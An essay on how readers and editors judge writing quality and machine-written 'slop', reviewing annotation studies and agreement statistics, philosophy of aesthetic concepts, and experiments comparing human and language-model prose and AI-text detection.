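This objection partly applies to readers too, because a bad paragraph usually contains a real reason to dislike it. The students who read Updike would surely have been right to say that the baby's death upset them. They were wrong about two descriptions that made no difference. People may well recognize a large, obvious cause, such as a false statement about something they know well, but misjudge which of many small features mattered.

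Ericsson and Simon (1980) explain in *Verbal Reports as Data* that people can reliably report what they are paying attention to, either as they think it or very soon afterwards. Their reports become unreliable when they have had time to forget, or when someone asks about information they never attended to, because they then have to infer an answer.

Both sides cite a 1931 experiment in which Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. The hardest solution was to fasten a weight to one cord and swing it. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord moving, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third of them said that the moving cord had helped. Nisbett and Wilson take this as evidence that people don't know what influenced them. But Ericsson and Simon point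 out that everyone who remembered reaching the solution in more than one step did mention the moving cord, and that those who didn't mention it remembered the idea arriving all at once.

This favours asking readers what they are thinking as they read. At the fourth sentence of the bread paragraph, a reader might say, "I still don't know whether to use the fridge." That remark reports a thought and identifies the problem better than a theory about punctuation would. But Ericsson and Simon also argue that asking people for things they wouldn't normally attend to changes how they think, so a reader who has to comment on every sentence is no longer reading as usual.

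A reader's dislike is better evidence than the reader's explanation of it. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know their own feelings and evaluations better than any observer does, and doubt only that people can see how those feelings came about. An editor who hears "I don't like this, it has too many dashes" has good reason to believe the dislike and to check whether the dashes caused it.

The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". He called knowledge we can't put into words tacit knowledge. His best-known example is that people can recognise one face among a million but usually can't say how. He thought this was because they rely on the face's features while focusing on the face as a whole. Readers similarly focus on what a text is about, so they tend not to examine the features that make it work or fail.

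Polanyi thought people could share such knowledge. He noted that witnesses who can't describe a face can help the police reconstruct it by choosing from pictures of noses, mouths and other features. Similarly, a reader who can't define what is wrong with a paragraph may be able to point to the sentence where it goes wrong, or pick the better of two revisions.

Nisbett and Wilson quote Polanyi's phrase "we can know more than we can tell" and add that people also tell more than they can know. The same reader can have a well-founded sense that a text is bad, built up over thousands of books, and still invent the reason.

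Training seems to help people report their reasons more accurately. Nisbett and Wilson found that clinical psychologists and stockbrokers could describe with at least some accuracy how they weighed evidence, and attributed this to the explicit rules these professionals had learned. AcaWiki's summary of Wilson and Schooler's experiments, *Thinking Too Much*, adds that analysing reasons didn't sway more knowledgeable people. The trained wine tasters could describe a wine and still recognise it.

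Experts differ from other people in many ways besides training, so these comparisons can't show that training is responsible. Melcher and Schooler addressed this in a later 2004 experiment by teaching beginners about mushrooms. Some practised telling mushrooms apart by sight, and others learned concepts and terms for classifying them. After this training, describing a mushroom made the first group worse at recognising it, but not the second. So practice alone may sharpen perception without making people better at explaining what they perceive. A reader who wants to explain a reaction probably needs to learn words for faults as well as read more.

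Those words can also mislead. Nisbett and Wilson would say that the stockbrokers were reciting the rules of their trade rather than drawing on any special insight into their own minds. An editor who has learned to distrust adverbs could blame an adverb as readily as other readers blame a dash. The editor can test the diagnosis by cutting the adverb and seeing whether the paragraph improves.

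## Readers agree more on where prose fails than on what to call it

Shaib and colleagues compared how professional editors labeled faults in news articles and short answers to questions. The editors seemed to highlight many of the same passages, but they agreed much less about what was wrong with them, and hardly at all about whether a whole text was slop. Inconsistent labels are less useful to a writer, who may think a sentence has two problems if one editor calls it incoherent and another calls it repetitive.

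### Seven labels for slop

The 19 specialists who defined slop for Shaib and colleagues gave overlapping answers, but no single fault appeared in most of them. Nine mentioned irrelevance, seven false statements, seven repetition and six incoherence. The researchers grouped the answers into a list of faults and merged those that seemed the same, such as vagueness and low information density.

Five copy editors then tested the list on ten articles and ten answers. They said whether each text seemed like slop, highlighted the faulty passages and gave each one or more labels. When they met to compare their work, they disagreed mostly about how to label passages, not which ones to highlight. They had to settle whether to record every fault or only the most important ones, and whether "fluency" meant correct grammar or natural-sounding language.

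They chose to define fluency as naturalness. Their guide's example of a failure is "The earthen area that formerly held the puddle was now dry", which is grammatical but not something anyone would say. But an appendix to the paper defines fluency as the correctness of the language, so the confusion continued after the meeting.

The final list had seven labels: density, relevance, factuality, bias, structure, coherence and tone. Fluency became part of tone. Some of the definitions overlap. The guide lists the lack of a point of view under both bias and tone, so an editor who finds that fault in an article could correctly choose either label. Bias also covers opposite faults, such as a film review that never judges the film and a claim that a policy was "universally beneficial".

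### Agreement beyond chance

Three of the editors, each with at least 15 years' experience, then annotated the rest of the collection. All three read the same 45 articles and 10 answers, so the researchers could compare their judgements.

The percentage of texts on which two editors agree is a poor measure, because even two people tossing coins agree half the time. Cohen's kappa, the usual agreement statistic, corrects for this:

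κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two judges would agree if each kept their usual rate of saying "slop" but chose the texts at random. The editors called 36% of the texts slop on average. Two judges with that rate would both say "slop" by chance 0.36 × 0.36 = 13% of the time and both say "not slop" 0.64 × 0.64 = 41% of the time, so their chance agreement is 0.539. If they agreed on 58% of texts, about four percentage points more than chance, kappa would be (0.58 − 0.539) ÷ (1 − 0.539), or about 0.09.

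The actual kappas for the three pairs of editors were −0.12, 0.01 and 0.11, which average zero. For news articles alone they were −0.15, 0.06 and 0.29. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* gives a common set of labels for kappa, which its inventors admitted was arbitrary. Under these labels, agreement is "poor" at zero or below, "slight" up to 0.20 and "fair" from 0.21 to 0.40.

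Shaib and colleagues warn that kappa looks poor here because slop was uncommon, but this explains very little of the result. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* explains that when an illness is rare, two doctors may agree about nearly every patient and still get a low kappa. The rate here was 36%, which isn't rare. At that rate, two judges have a chance agreement of 0.539, only a little above 0.5, the lowest possible for two judges with the same rate.

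### A more generous statistic

The paper also reports Gwet's AC1, an alternative to kappa. It uses the same formula but replaces chance agreement with 2π(1 − π), where π is the average rate of saying "slop". At a rate of 36%, that value is 0.461, and the imaginary judges who agreed on 58% of texts would score 0.22 instead of 0.09.

AC1 is based on the idea that judges guess only on hard cases, so kappa discounts too much of their agreement as luck. AC1 can give more intuitive results. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* describes pairs of clinicians who agreed on at least 88% of diagnoses of one personality disorder. The lowest kappa among these pairs was 0.565, with an AC1 of 0.757.

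Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, point out that 2π(1 − π) is how often two independent judges with the same rate would *disagree*. AC1 therefore rises as a label's rate moves away from 50%, even if the judges' answers are unrelated. In their example, two judges each say yes to 90% of cases and agree on 80%. They never say no to the same case, so this is the lowest agreement possible at those rates. Kappa is −0.11, but AC1 is 0.76.

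AC1 isn't zero for guesswork either. Two judges who marked 36% of texts as slop at random would score (0.539 − 0.461) ÷ (1 − 0.461), or about 0.15. The editors' scores were 0.07, 0.16 and 0.21, which average about 0.15. By either statistic, their verdicts on slop look much like those of three people choosing independently. Agreement on the news articles was slightly better, averaging 0.27 against about 0.19 for guesswork.

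### What the editors called the faults

The editors agreed somewhat better on some of the individual labels. The table compares whether they used each label anywhere in a text.

| Label | Typical fault | Kappa, all three editors | Kappa, editors 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | A claim is false or invented | 0.18 | 0.51 |
| Density | Many words give little information | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| Relevance | The text doesn't address the question | 0.17 | 0.21 |
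| Bias | The point of view is missing or one-sided | 0.15 | 0.32 |
| Structure | The text repeats itself or follows a formula | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Coherence | The ideas are hard to follow | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Tone | The style doesn't suit the context | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Agreement is highest for factuality and lowest for tone, probably because an editor can look up whether a scientist exists but must rely on judgment to decide whether a paragraph sounds right.

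Editor 3 agreed with the others on factuality hardly more than by chance. This editor also highlighted about 13 passages per article, compared with six for editor 1 and four for editor 2. Someone who marks that much will use most of the labels in most texts. The editors attributed their differences to editing style.

Shaib and colleagues describe four of the labels, including density, as dependable because their AC1 was above 0.5. This is too generous. Editors 1 and 2 had an AC1 of 0.94 for density, but mainly because neither used the label in 51 of the 55 shared texts. At least one of them used it in the other four, and the published figures imply that both did in only one.

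A fairer measure of the editors' shared judgement corrects for chance but gives partial credit when their sets of labels overlap. They scored 0.37 to 0.44 on it within three broad groups of faults, so they often had some labels in common even when the full sets differed. For example, all three highlighted a passage claiming that "witch" is "not merely a word but an archetype", and their complaints about it included both incoherence and a lack of fluency.

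### How much did the highlights overlap?

Overlap scores are the evidence that editors agree on where prose fails. They are meant to show how much of one editor's highlighted text another editor also highlighted, whatever labels they gave it. The scores were 0.80 for editors 1 and 2, 0.67 for editors 2 and 3, and 0.64 for editors 1 and 3.

These scores probably overstate the agreement. They aren't corrected for chance, and a text in which neither editor highlights anything scores a perfect 1. The researchers compared the articles paragraph by paragraph, so paragraphs that both editors left blank may have raised the scores a lot. For example, if two editors both leave six of an article's ten paragraphs blank, and only 20% of their highlighting overlaps in each of the other four, their average score is (6 × 1 + 4 × 0.2) ÷ 10, or 0.68. The real editors scored about the same. Of the real editors,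 the two who highlighted the least also had the highest score, as we would expect if shared blanks raised it.

Some of the overlap surely reflects real agreement. Editor 3 highlighted roughly a quarter of an average article, so another editor's highlights would land on the same text about a quarter of the time by chance. A much higher overlap in the paragraphs that both editors marked would be good evidence that the editors see faults in the same places. The researchers could check this by leaving out the unmarked paragraphs, then moving one editor's highlights to random places and measuring how far the score fell. Until someone does, the best evidence that the editors agree about location is their meeting, where they argued mostly about labels.

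Even if the overlap in highlights is real, editors can still disagree about whether a text is slop. Editors 1 and 2 had the highest overlap but the lowest kappa for slop, −0.12. The guide allowed editors to highlight bad passages and still judge them too minor to make the text slop. The editors also gave their verdict before highlighting, so it was a first impression.

### What predicted the verdict

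The faults associated with a verdict of slop depended on the kind of text. For news articles, they were poor coherence, unsuitable tone, low density, irrelevance and bias. For answers to questions, factual and structural faults mattered most. The answers averaged only 55 words, which leaves little room for padding, and people who ask questions presumably care more about accuracy than style.

The faults linked to a verdict of slop also varied by editor. Density, relevance, factuality and bias predicted editor 1's verdicts. Only density clearly predicted editor 2's, and no label clearly predicted editor 3's. Skilled editors with such different standards can disagree about slop even when all of them are careful.

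Shaib and colleagues also tried to predict the verdicts from features that software can measure. They report AUROC, the chance that a program scores a random slop text higher than a random acceptable one. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect program gets 1. Standard measures of qualities such as repetition and word difficulty did poorly. Features of syntax, such as the mix of parts of speech, the length of noun phrases and how deeply clauses nest, did best overall, at 0.64 to 0.68, but the standard measures did better than syntax on news articles.

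An AUROC of 0.68 means the program would put about one pair in three in the wrong order. The score also doesn't show that syntax caused the verdicts. Padded writing may well have longer noun phrases, for example, but an editor is unlikely to object to their average length.

A separate reward model, trained on ratings of writing quality, correlated only weakly (0.25) with the slop verdict for news, but more strongly (0.48) with the number of highlighted passages. A count of faults seems to measure quality better than a yes-or-no verdict, perhaps because it doesn't depend on how many faults each editor requires before calling a text slop.

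Automated judges did badly even when given the editors' full guide. GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini labeled only 3% to 8% of texts as slop, compared with about 35% for the editors, and their kappas with the editors were between −0.01 and 0.03. The low kappas don't count heavily against the models, because the editors agreed no better with one another and so gave the models no shared standard to match. But differences in the editors' tastes don't explain why the models labeled so few texts as slop.

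When the researchers asked GPT-5 about one fault at a time, it flagged faults far more often than the editors did. It flagged low density in every text and bias in 91%, while the editors found low density in 32% and bias in 14%. The same model could therefore seem far too lenient or far too strict, depending on how the researchers asked the question.

GPT-5 was also poor at finding the faulty passages. According to the paper's text, 8% of what it highlighted matched the editors' highlights, and it found 12% of what they had marked. A table in the paper lists these figures as 14% and 11%. Showing GPT-5 five examples hardly helped. A much smaller model, which the researchers trained on editors' highlights, did better. About a third of its highlighting matched the editors', though it found only 22% of what they had marked according to the text, or 30% according to the table. These models date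 from 2025, and newer ones may do better, but they would be judged against the same unclear standard.

### Fifty-three readers in 1961

Skilled readers disagreed about writing long before machines produced prose. For *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, Diederich, French and Carlton (1961) had 53 distinguished readers grade 300 papers by first-year college students to see how opinions differed when nobody controlled the grading. The readers included English teachers, scientists, lawyers, business executives, and writers and editors.

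There were nine possible grades, and 94% of the papers received at least seven different ones. No paper received fewer than five. With 53 readers, one or two unusual graders can easily add to the number of different grades a paper receives, so the correlation between readers is a better measure of agreement. The median correlation was 0.31, which indicates weak but real agreement.

The 1961 readers still agreed more than the editors did on slop. The two results can be roughly compared because kappa equals the ordinary correlation between two judges' answers when both use a yes-or-no label equally often. The 1961 readers had an advantage because the students' ability varied widely, and it is easier to agree on papers that differ greatly in quality. Professional journalism and polished machine prose probably differ less. The editors also had to decide how bad a text must be to count as slop,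 and grading requires no such cutoff.

Diederich and colleagues traced more than half of the variation in grades to random error or the tastes of individual readers. The rest included substantial agreement about general merit. They also found five "schools of thought", groups of readers with similar standards. Readers in each field agreed slightly more with the English teachers than with one another, so the schools didn't simply follow profession.

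Averaging many readers' grades gives a consistent result despite the weak agreement, because individual tastes tend to cancel out. If two readers' grades correlate at 0.31, the standard formula predicts that the average grade from 53 readers would correlate about 0.96 with the average from another 53 like them. But averaging keeps only what the readers share, so if one group of readers cares about ideas and another about wording, the average grade won't show a student which to work on.

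### Why no list defines "graceful"

Better definitions would have settled some of the editors' disputes, such as the one about fluency. But the philosopher Frank Sibley argued in *Aesthetic Concepts* (1959) that some words can't have the kind of definition a labelling guide needs. Anyone with normal eyesight can see that a line is curved or a colour is pale, but seeing that a vase is graceful requires what Sibley called taste, an ability to notice such qualities. The vase is graceful because of its curves and proportions, and a small change to them can spoil its grace, but no description of them guarantees that the vase is graceful.

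Sibley contrasted words like "graceful" and "delicate" with "square", which applies to anything with four equal sides and four right angles. "Intelligent" is looser, but enough of the right evidence will settle whether a person is intelligent. Features can't establish that "graceful" or "delicate" applies. A painting may have the pale colours and slender, curving lines that typically go with delicacy and still be insipid. Features can rule such words out, though, since a picture entirely in pale pastels can't be garish.

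Three short sentences with no connectives can make a chase scene tense but a job application choppy. A rule that editors should mark short sentences as choppy would be wrong for the chase scene, and adding an exception for chase scenes would only lead to more exceptions.

Sibley denied that features guarantee grace, but his argument allows that they tend to accompany it. Such words therefore needn't be arbitrary, and software might predict them, just as a person with no eye for grace might learn to guess which vases other people would call graceful. Even an AUROC of 0.99, let alone 0.68, wouldn't refute his view, though at 0.99 the lack of a definition would matter less in practice. The philosopher Ted Cohen objected more directly in 1973 that some lines are so obviously graceful that seeing their grace takes no special taste. If he is right, it is hard to separate the words that take taste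 to apply from those that don't.

An editor may have something useful to say about a paragraph even if they can't prove it lifeless by listing its features. Arnold Isenberg explained how in *Critical Communication* (1949), which attacks the view that a critic's reason supports a verdict only through a general rule. His example was a critic who had described a wavelike outline in El Greco's *The Burial of Count Orgaz*. On the view Isenberg attacked, that outline is a reason to praise the painting only if wavelike outlines make paintings better in general. Nobody believes they do, but the critic's remark is still good criticism.

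Isenberg concluded that a critic who calls the line in a painting "wavelike" is giving "directions for perceiving". A viewer who follows the line around the figures sees something that the word could not convey without the painting. Similarly, an editor might tell a writer, "Read the last word of each sentence aloud." Whether the criticism succeeds depends on what the writer then hears, not on a rule about last words.

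He also thought that two people could see the same thing in a work and still judge it differently. Editors who highlighted the same passages but disagreed about slop may have done this. On this view, highlighting a passage is much of the critic's work, and the label is a rough hint about what to look for there.

Monroe Beardsley replied to this kind of view in *On the Generality of Critical Reasons* (1962). He argued that if a quality makes one work bad, it must have some bearing on other works, or it isn't a reason for calling that work bad. He proposed that unity, complexity and intensity, considered by themselves, always count in a work's favour. Other features help or harm a work by affecting these three, and the same feature can do either. For example, the drunken porter in *Macbeth* makes the murder around him more horrible, but a comic drunk could ruin another tragedy.

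This explains why repetition is only sometimes a fault. In Martin Luther King's "I Have a Dream" speech, each repetition of that phrase introduces a new hope and adds to the intensity, whereas the chatbot's four contrasts about patience add nothing. An editor can give the same general reason in both cases without a rule about repetition.

Beardsley's reasons are general but not easy to apply, because "unified" is one of the words that Sibley thought required taste. Two editors who disagree about coherence may disagree about unity too. But in 1983 Sibley accepted that qualities such as grace and elegance normally count in a work's favour, so both views allow general reasons that mention unity or grace. Neither supports a general rule about dashes. Beardsley's list also suits art better than advice about storing bread, which can be unified and still be wrong.

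### "Flow", "voice" and "soulless"

Readers often say that AI writing doesn't flow, has no voice or is soulless. These complaints are vague for different reasons, so it helps to ask different questions about each.

"Flow" can refer to rhythm, to the links between sentences or to the order of the ideas. Machine prose tends to have plenty of links but may have no argument, so one reader could say that a paragraph flows well while another says that it doesn't flow at all, and both could be right about what they noticed. Asking each reader to mark where the flow stops would show whether they disagree about the text or only about the word, while asking them to define flow probably wouldn't help much.

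"Voice" sometimes means the habits that make a writer recognisable, and sometimes the impression that someone holds the views on the page. A chatbot that always uses the same three devices is easy to recognise but may never take a position. An editor who asks for "more voice" in an article comparing two policies might get jokes and slang when the article needed an opinion. Asking the writer which policy they would choose would be clearer.

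"Soulless" is harder, because it describes an absence and implies that no person wrote the text. Sibley would not expect any list of features to define it, and a reader may not find a particular phrase to highlight. Isenberg's approach still works if the critic has something to compare. One letter of condolence might say, "Your father was a kind man, and many people will miss him." Its grammar, tone and facts are all fine. Another might say, "Your father lent me his ladder in 1994 and never asked for it back." Unlike the first sentence, which would suit almost any father, this one is specific to the man who died. A reader who found the first letter soulless might not be able to say why until they saw the second.

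## Which readers notice what, and how knowing the source changes the verdict

Comparing two letters of condolence can help a reader see what one lacks, but different readers may notice different things. They may also change their minds when they learn that a machine wrote one of the letters. Experiments have tested both possibilities, though mostly with short texts and models from 2024 and 2025.

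### Fifty authors, imitated twice

In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) had 28 writers compete with language models at imitating other authors. All but one of the writers had finished or were taking a Master of Fine Arts (MFA) in creative writing, and several had contracts with major publishers. They chose whom to imitate from a list of 50 authors, including Han Kang, Ernest Hemingway and Margaret Atwood. For each author, the instructions gave twenty sample passages, a description of the author's style and a summary of what should happen in a new passage of 200 to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions.

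Judges then read a human passage and a machine passage with the same content and picked the better written one, without being told who had written either. In a separate task, they also saw the author's original and picked the closer imitation. Three of the 28 writers and five lay readers judged each pair. No writer judged a pair containing their own work, and the lay readers came from a pool of 131 college-educated people in Britain and the United States. Each group's verdict was its majority choice.

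Chakrabarty and Dhillon repeated the contest with a model that had been fine-tuned, or trained further, on the authors' books. They bought the books of 30 living authors from the list, cut the books into passages and had GPT-4o describe what happened in each one. They then trained GPT-4o to write each passage from its description, leaving out the passages that the writers had to imitate.

The table gives the share of verdicts that went to the human passage.

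| Judges and question | Against prompted models | Against the fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, better writing | 82.7% | 37.8% |
| Lay readers, better writing | 44.0% | 31.1% |
| Experts, closer to the author's style | 72.0% | 18.9% |
| Lay readers, closer to the author's style | 52.7% | 20.0% |

Experts strongly preferred the human writing to the prompted models' writing, but they preferred the fine-tuned model's writing in 62.2% of their verdicts. The switch from three models to one doesn't explain this change, because experts had preferred GPT-4o's writing in only 12% of their verdicts before it was fine-tuned.

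For prompted models, lay readers preferred the human passage in 66 of 150 pairs. Someone who tossed a coin for each pair would choose the human passage 66 times or fewer about 8% of the time, so Chakrabarty and Dhillon's summary that lay judges "consistently preferred AI writing" is too strong for these pairs.

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), a larger companion study, collected judgements from 516 general readers, who did favour the prompted models' writing. The reported odds ratio of 1.82 means that they chose the machine passage only about 57% of the time. This ratio divides the machine passage's odds of being chosen by the human passage's, so it is the square of the ordinary odds. If p is the share of choices that went to the machine passage, then (p ÷ (1 − p))² = 1.82, which gives the 57%.

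The same conversion implies that individual experts chose the prompted machine passage about 27% of the time. Majority voting made the experts look more united than they were, because 2–1 and 3–0 votes both count as one verdict.

Even so, the experts agreed with one another far more than the editors who labelled slop did. Their kappas ranged from 0.41 to 0.67 for writing quality and from 0.54 to 0.58 for style, while the lay readers' kappas ranged from 0.07 to 0.22. It probably helped that the experts only had to pick the better of two passages, without deciding how bad a passage must be to count as slop. But the lay readers had the same task and still hardly agreed. Their tastes may differ more, or some of them may have read less carefully, and the kappas can't distinguish between these explanations.

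### "Easier to follow"

Chakrabarty and Dhillon asked all the judges to explain their choices in two to five sentences and to quote from the passages. Lay readers often wrote that a passage flowed well or was "easier to follow". They called passages moving or beautiful but seldom said why. Experts wrote more (126 words on average, against 79) and quoted more. They discussed the narrator's point of view, what an image contributed, and whether a detail revealed anything about a character.

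Gemini's imitation of the essayist Roxane Gay drew one of the clearest complaints. The passage was about a feminist whose tastes don't always match her principles. A human writer put her on a subway platform, nodding along to a catchy song with misogynistic lyrics, and ended by comparing her to a rat she had seen by the track. Gemini's narrator called herself "a walking paradox in pink" and then "a kaleidoscope of conflicting emotions", and was still celebrating her contradictions at the end. All three experts chose the human version. One had lost track of how often Gemini repeated the idea and listed five wordings of it.

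That complaint is about a structural failure. Replacing "kaleidoscope" with a plainer word would not stop the passage from making one point over and over. Another expert found "little flow to the ideas" in the same passage, but may have meant a different kind of flow from the one lay readers praised.

Sometimes experts and lay readers noticed the same thing but valued it differently. In one pair of texts, a man comes out to his family, friends and colleagues in a defensive group email. An expert liked the version with the more "idiosyncratic narrative voice", full of internet slang, because it helped to explain the character. A lay reader had to reread that version and preferred the simple language of the other. In another case, a lay reader asked why the sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace were "so unbearably long". Wallace was famous for long sentences, so this is a poor objection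 to the imitation, but it may accurately describe what reading it was like.

The experts' reasons are more useful to a writer because they point to something on the page. They aren't necessarily truer, since people can invent detailed reasons as easily as vague ones. A reason is more credible when experts give it without consulting each other. Two of them objected to an imitation of Annie Ernaux whose narrator explains that her class was "written all over my face", and preferred a version in which she admits that she didn't know what yogurt was. But Chakrabarty and Dhillon chose this example to illustrate agreement. They didn't count how often experts' reasons matched, or how often one expert praised a line that another criticised.

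### Writers who doubted their own criteria

A few weeks later, 21 of the writers agreed to an hour-long interview. Chakrabarty and Dhillon sent each of them 15 pairs of passages in advance. In ten pairs, another judge had preferred a machine passage to the writer's own, and in the other five, the writer had preferred a machine passage to another person's.

Some writers questioned how they had judged. One had been "looking primarily for just readability" and worried that they had chosen the easier passage over the more unusual one. Another observed that readers react immediately to a short passage without context, which favours writing that seems smooth and polished. Lay readers gave similar reasons, which suggests that experts also rely on ease of reading when they have little else to judge by.

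Others doubted themselves more generally. One was "pretty horrified" at failing to recognise machine writing, and another wondered what in their own work a model couldn't copy. Several decided that the value of writing lies more in what the writer learns or means by it than in the finished page.

That may well be true, but the writers reached this conclusion after learning that they had preferred the machine's pages, so a critic could say they changed their standard to escape the result. The interviews also skewed the writers' view of their own judgement, because every pair they received was one the machine had won. A writer who had also seen the many prompted passages that experts rejected might have been less shaken.

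### What a 450-word passage can't test

These results support a fairly narrow claim about sentences and short passages. When a model works from instructions alone, trained readers see faults in its writing that lay readers miss or don't mind. Fine-tuning removes enough of those faults that the same trained readers prefer the result. They made both choices blind, so they can't simply have been loyal to human writing.

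The experiment doesn't test plot. A passage of 200 to 450 words has little room for one, and the instructions already specified who was in the scene and what happened, so a model that tends to end stories with the hero's quiet acceptance had no chance to do so. Chakrabarty and Dhillon accept that their conclusions don't extend to longer work.

The human writers were also at a disadvantage. They were imitating someone else for $75 a passage, and good writers aren't necessarily good mimics. An author writing in their own voice might have done better against the fine-tuned model.

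Writing programmes may also have partly shaped the experts' taste. One interviewed writer said that students arrive having read "all the same books", and another compared AI's "homogenizing voice" to the effect of American MFA courses. If two judges learned from similar teachers to distrust explanation, they will both dislike a narrator who explains her social class. Their agreement would be real, but a panel of crime novelists or newspaper editors might agree just as well on different choices. The writers came only from the United States, so the experiment can't show how widely their standards are shared.

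### Readers who know a model's habits

Judging prose and recognising who wrote it are different skills. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) tested recognition in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*. Their readers saw 300 non-fiction articles, half from publications such as National Geographic and The New York Times and half from models given the same headlines. For each article, the readers decided whether a person or a model had written it, rated their confidence, marked the passages they took as evidence and explained their decision.

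Four readers who never used language models, or didn't use them for writing, did no better than chance at telling machine-written articles from human ones in the first 60 articles. They labeled 57% of the machine articles and about 52% of the human ones as machine-written, yet their average confidence was 4.03 out of 5. Five readers who often used models for writing or editing caught 93% of the machine articles in the same set and mislabeled about 3% of the human ones. By majority vote, those five misjudged only one of the 300 articles.

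The non-users had plausible but wrong theories. They took any fancy word as a sign of a machine, while the frequent users knew which words models overused. They expected people to write more grammatically than models, but models were the more grammatical writers. They also attributed anything neutral in tone to machines, which led them to mistake many journalists' writing for AI output.

The researchers selected these five for accuracy, although the study's title suggests that frequent use is enough to make someone a good detector. One came from the first group of volunteers. The other four came from ten experienced editors and writers who used models often. These ten first had to judge five articles that most of the original volunteers had got wrong. Five failed this test, and a sixth fell short on the remaining articles. So the study shows how well some frequent users can do. The selection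 also inflates the 93% figure, but it doesn't affect the group's later results on 240 new articles.

The table shows the clues that the five readers mentioned most often. One explanation could mention several, and GPT-4o did the sorting.

| Clue | Share of explanations | What suggested a machine |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 53.1% | Overused words such as "crucial" and "testament" |
| Sentence structure | 35.9% | "Not only … but also", lists of exactly three |
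| Grammar and punctuation | 24.8% | Faultless grammar, with few dashes |
| Originality | 23.7% | Safe writing without humour or surprises |
| Quotations | 22.3% | Everyone quoted sounds alike |
| Clarity | 19.5% | Too much explanation, irrelevant details |

The most common clues are surface markers, as one would expect when readers are asked who wrote a text. Contrary to the popular list, these readers took dashes as a sign of a human writer, and one praised an article's mixture of "dashes, brackets, quotes" as evidence that a person had written it. Other clues require more understanding. For example, a reader has to compare several quotations to notice that every expert in an article talks the same way.

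The clues also misled readers. When the five readers wrongly accused a human writer, 31% of their explanations mentioned vocabulary, usually because a journalist had used a word like "delve". One reader took contractions and slang as proof that a person had written the article. This worked until OpenAI's o1-pro began writing informally, and the reader's success rate on its articles fell to 17%. Russell and colleagues then paid all five for their lists of clues and told o1-pro to avoid every clue on them. That reader caught none of the resulting articles, but the majority vote of the five was right about all 60, partly because the readers relied on different clues. Only one had noticed how often models named people Emily or Sarah. At least one of those names appeared in 63% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude's.

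Nobody asked these readers which articles were better. A fictional source called Emily is a good clue to who wrote an article, but the name itself is not a fault in the prose, although inventing the source is. The readers' skill at telling who wrote an article comes from familiarity with certain models, so it may fade as those models change.

### What a crowd agrees about

Asking more lay readers doesn't necessarily make up for the faults they miss, because averaging cancels out individual tastes but can't supply a standard that the group doesn't share. Two 2026 reanalyses of SummEval show how badly this approach can fail. SummEval is a collection of 1,600 news summaries that 16 computer systems wrote from 100 articles. Three experts on summarisation and five paid crowd workers rated every summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance.

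Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, found almost no correlation between the experts' and crowd workers' average ratings on the four criteria (0.006 to 0.072). The crowd workers did agree with each other, since one worker's ratings correlated at 0.61 to 0.63 with the average of the other four. This makes carelessness an unlikely explanation and suggests that the crowd workers were rating something different from what the experts were rating.

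It is unclear what it was. Experts' ratings depended noticeably on which system had written a summary, as they should if some systems were better than others, but the crowd's ratings didn't. They varied somewhat with the news article and hardly at all with the length of the summary. Narayanan found that the scores of one model used as an automated judge correlated 0.55 on average with the experts' ratings and 0.04 with the crowd's. How good the judge appears therefore depends heavily on which group it is checked against.

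In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that counts near misses as partial agreement. Alpha between the crowd's median ratings and the experts' was 0.02 for coherence, 0.06 for relevance, −0.35 for consistency and −0.39 for fluency.

The figures are probably negative because the groups used different parts of the scale. Experts gave 86% of the summaries a median of 5 for fluency, while the crowd's most common rating was 4 on every criterion. Such a difference lowers alpha even when neither group's ratings predict the other's. The near-zero correlations rule out the possibility that the crowd preferred the summaries that experts disliked.

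Haldar and colleagues also found that the crowd barely distinguished between the four criteria. The average agreement between its ratings on different criteria was 0.45, compared with 0.05 for the experts. One summary shows why the criteria need separate attention. It says that Paul Merson came on for Tottenham with seven minutes left, but Merson was a columnist mocking the player who did. The experts gave the summary 1 for consistency and a median of 3 for fluency. A reader who hadn't read the article would have no reason to mark it down for consistency.

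These ratings don't establish that experts are better judges than crowd workers. The experts rated the summaries twice and saw one another's scores before the second round, while the crowd workers rated them once and alone. In the first round, the experts agreed with one another slightly less than the crowd workers did (alpha of 0.41 against 0.49). Narayanan concludes only that one panel can't replace the other. The summaries also came from old systems that made cruder mistakes than current models do, so the comparison might differ for current models.

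### The same text under two labels

Some people suspect that complaints about AI writing are mostly prejudice. A direct test is to give everyone the same text and change only the stated author.

Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, tested whether being told who wrote a story changes how readers rate it. They used two cheerful stories of about 200 words, both by Claude. Some readers were told that the author was "J. Taylor, an American short fiction writer", some that it was Claude, and some nothing. Ratings of creativity, enjoyment, originality and willingness to recommend the story, combined on a seven-point scale, averaged 4.72 with the human label, 4.52 with the AI label and 4.37 with none. None of these differences was statistically reliable.

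This doesn't show that labels make no difference. The experiment had 254 readers in three groups, enough to detect a medium-sized effect but not a small one. The published averages and spreads are consistent with a penalty for the AI label of up to about 0.6 of a point, or with a slight advantage. The analysis also left out 43 people who couldn't remember who the author was supposed to be. That is a reasonable precaution, but outside the experiment some readers will also forget the label, and the result doesn't cover them.

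The label had a much clearer effect on how long readers thought the story took to write. They typically guessed about two and a half hours for J. Taylor and about six minutes for Claude. Readers who guessed a longer time also tended to enjoy the story more, even among those who knew that Claude had written it. Todasco and Cesare suggest that people treat effort as a sign of quality, but people may also assume that a story they enjoy took longer to write.

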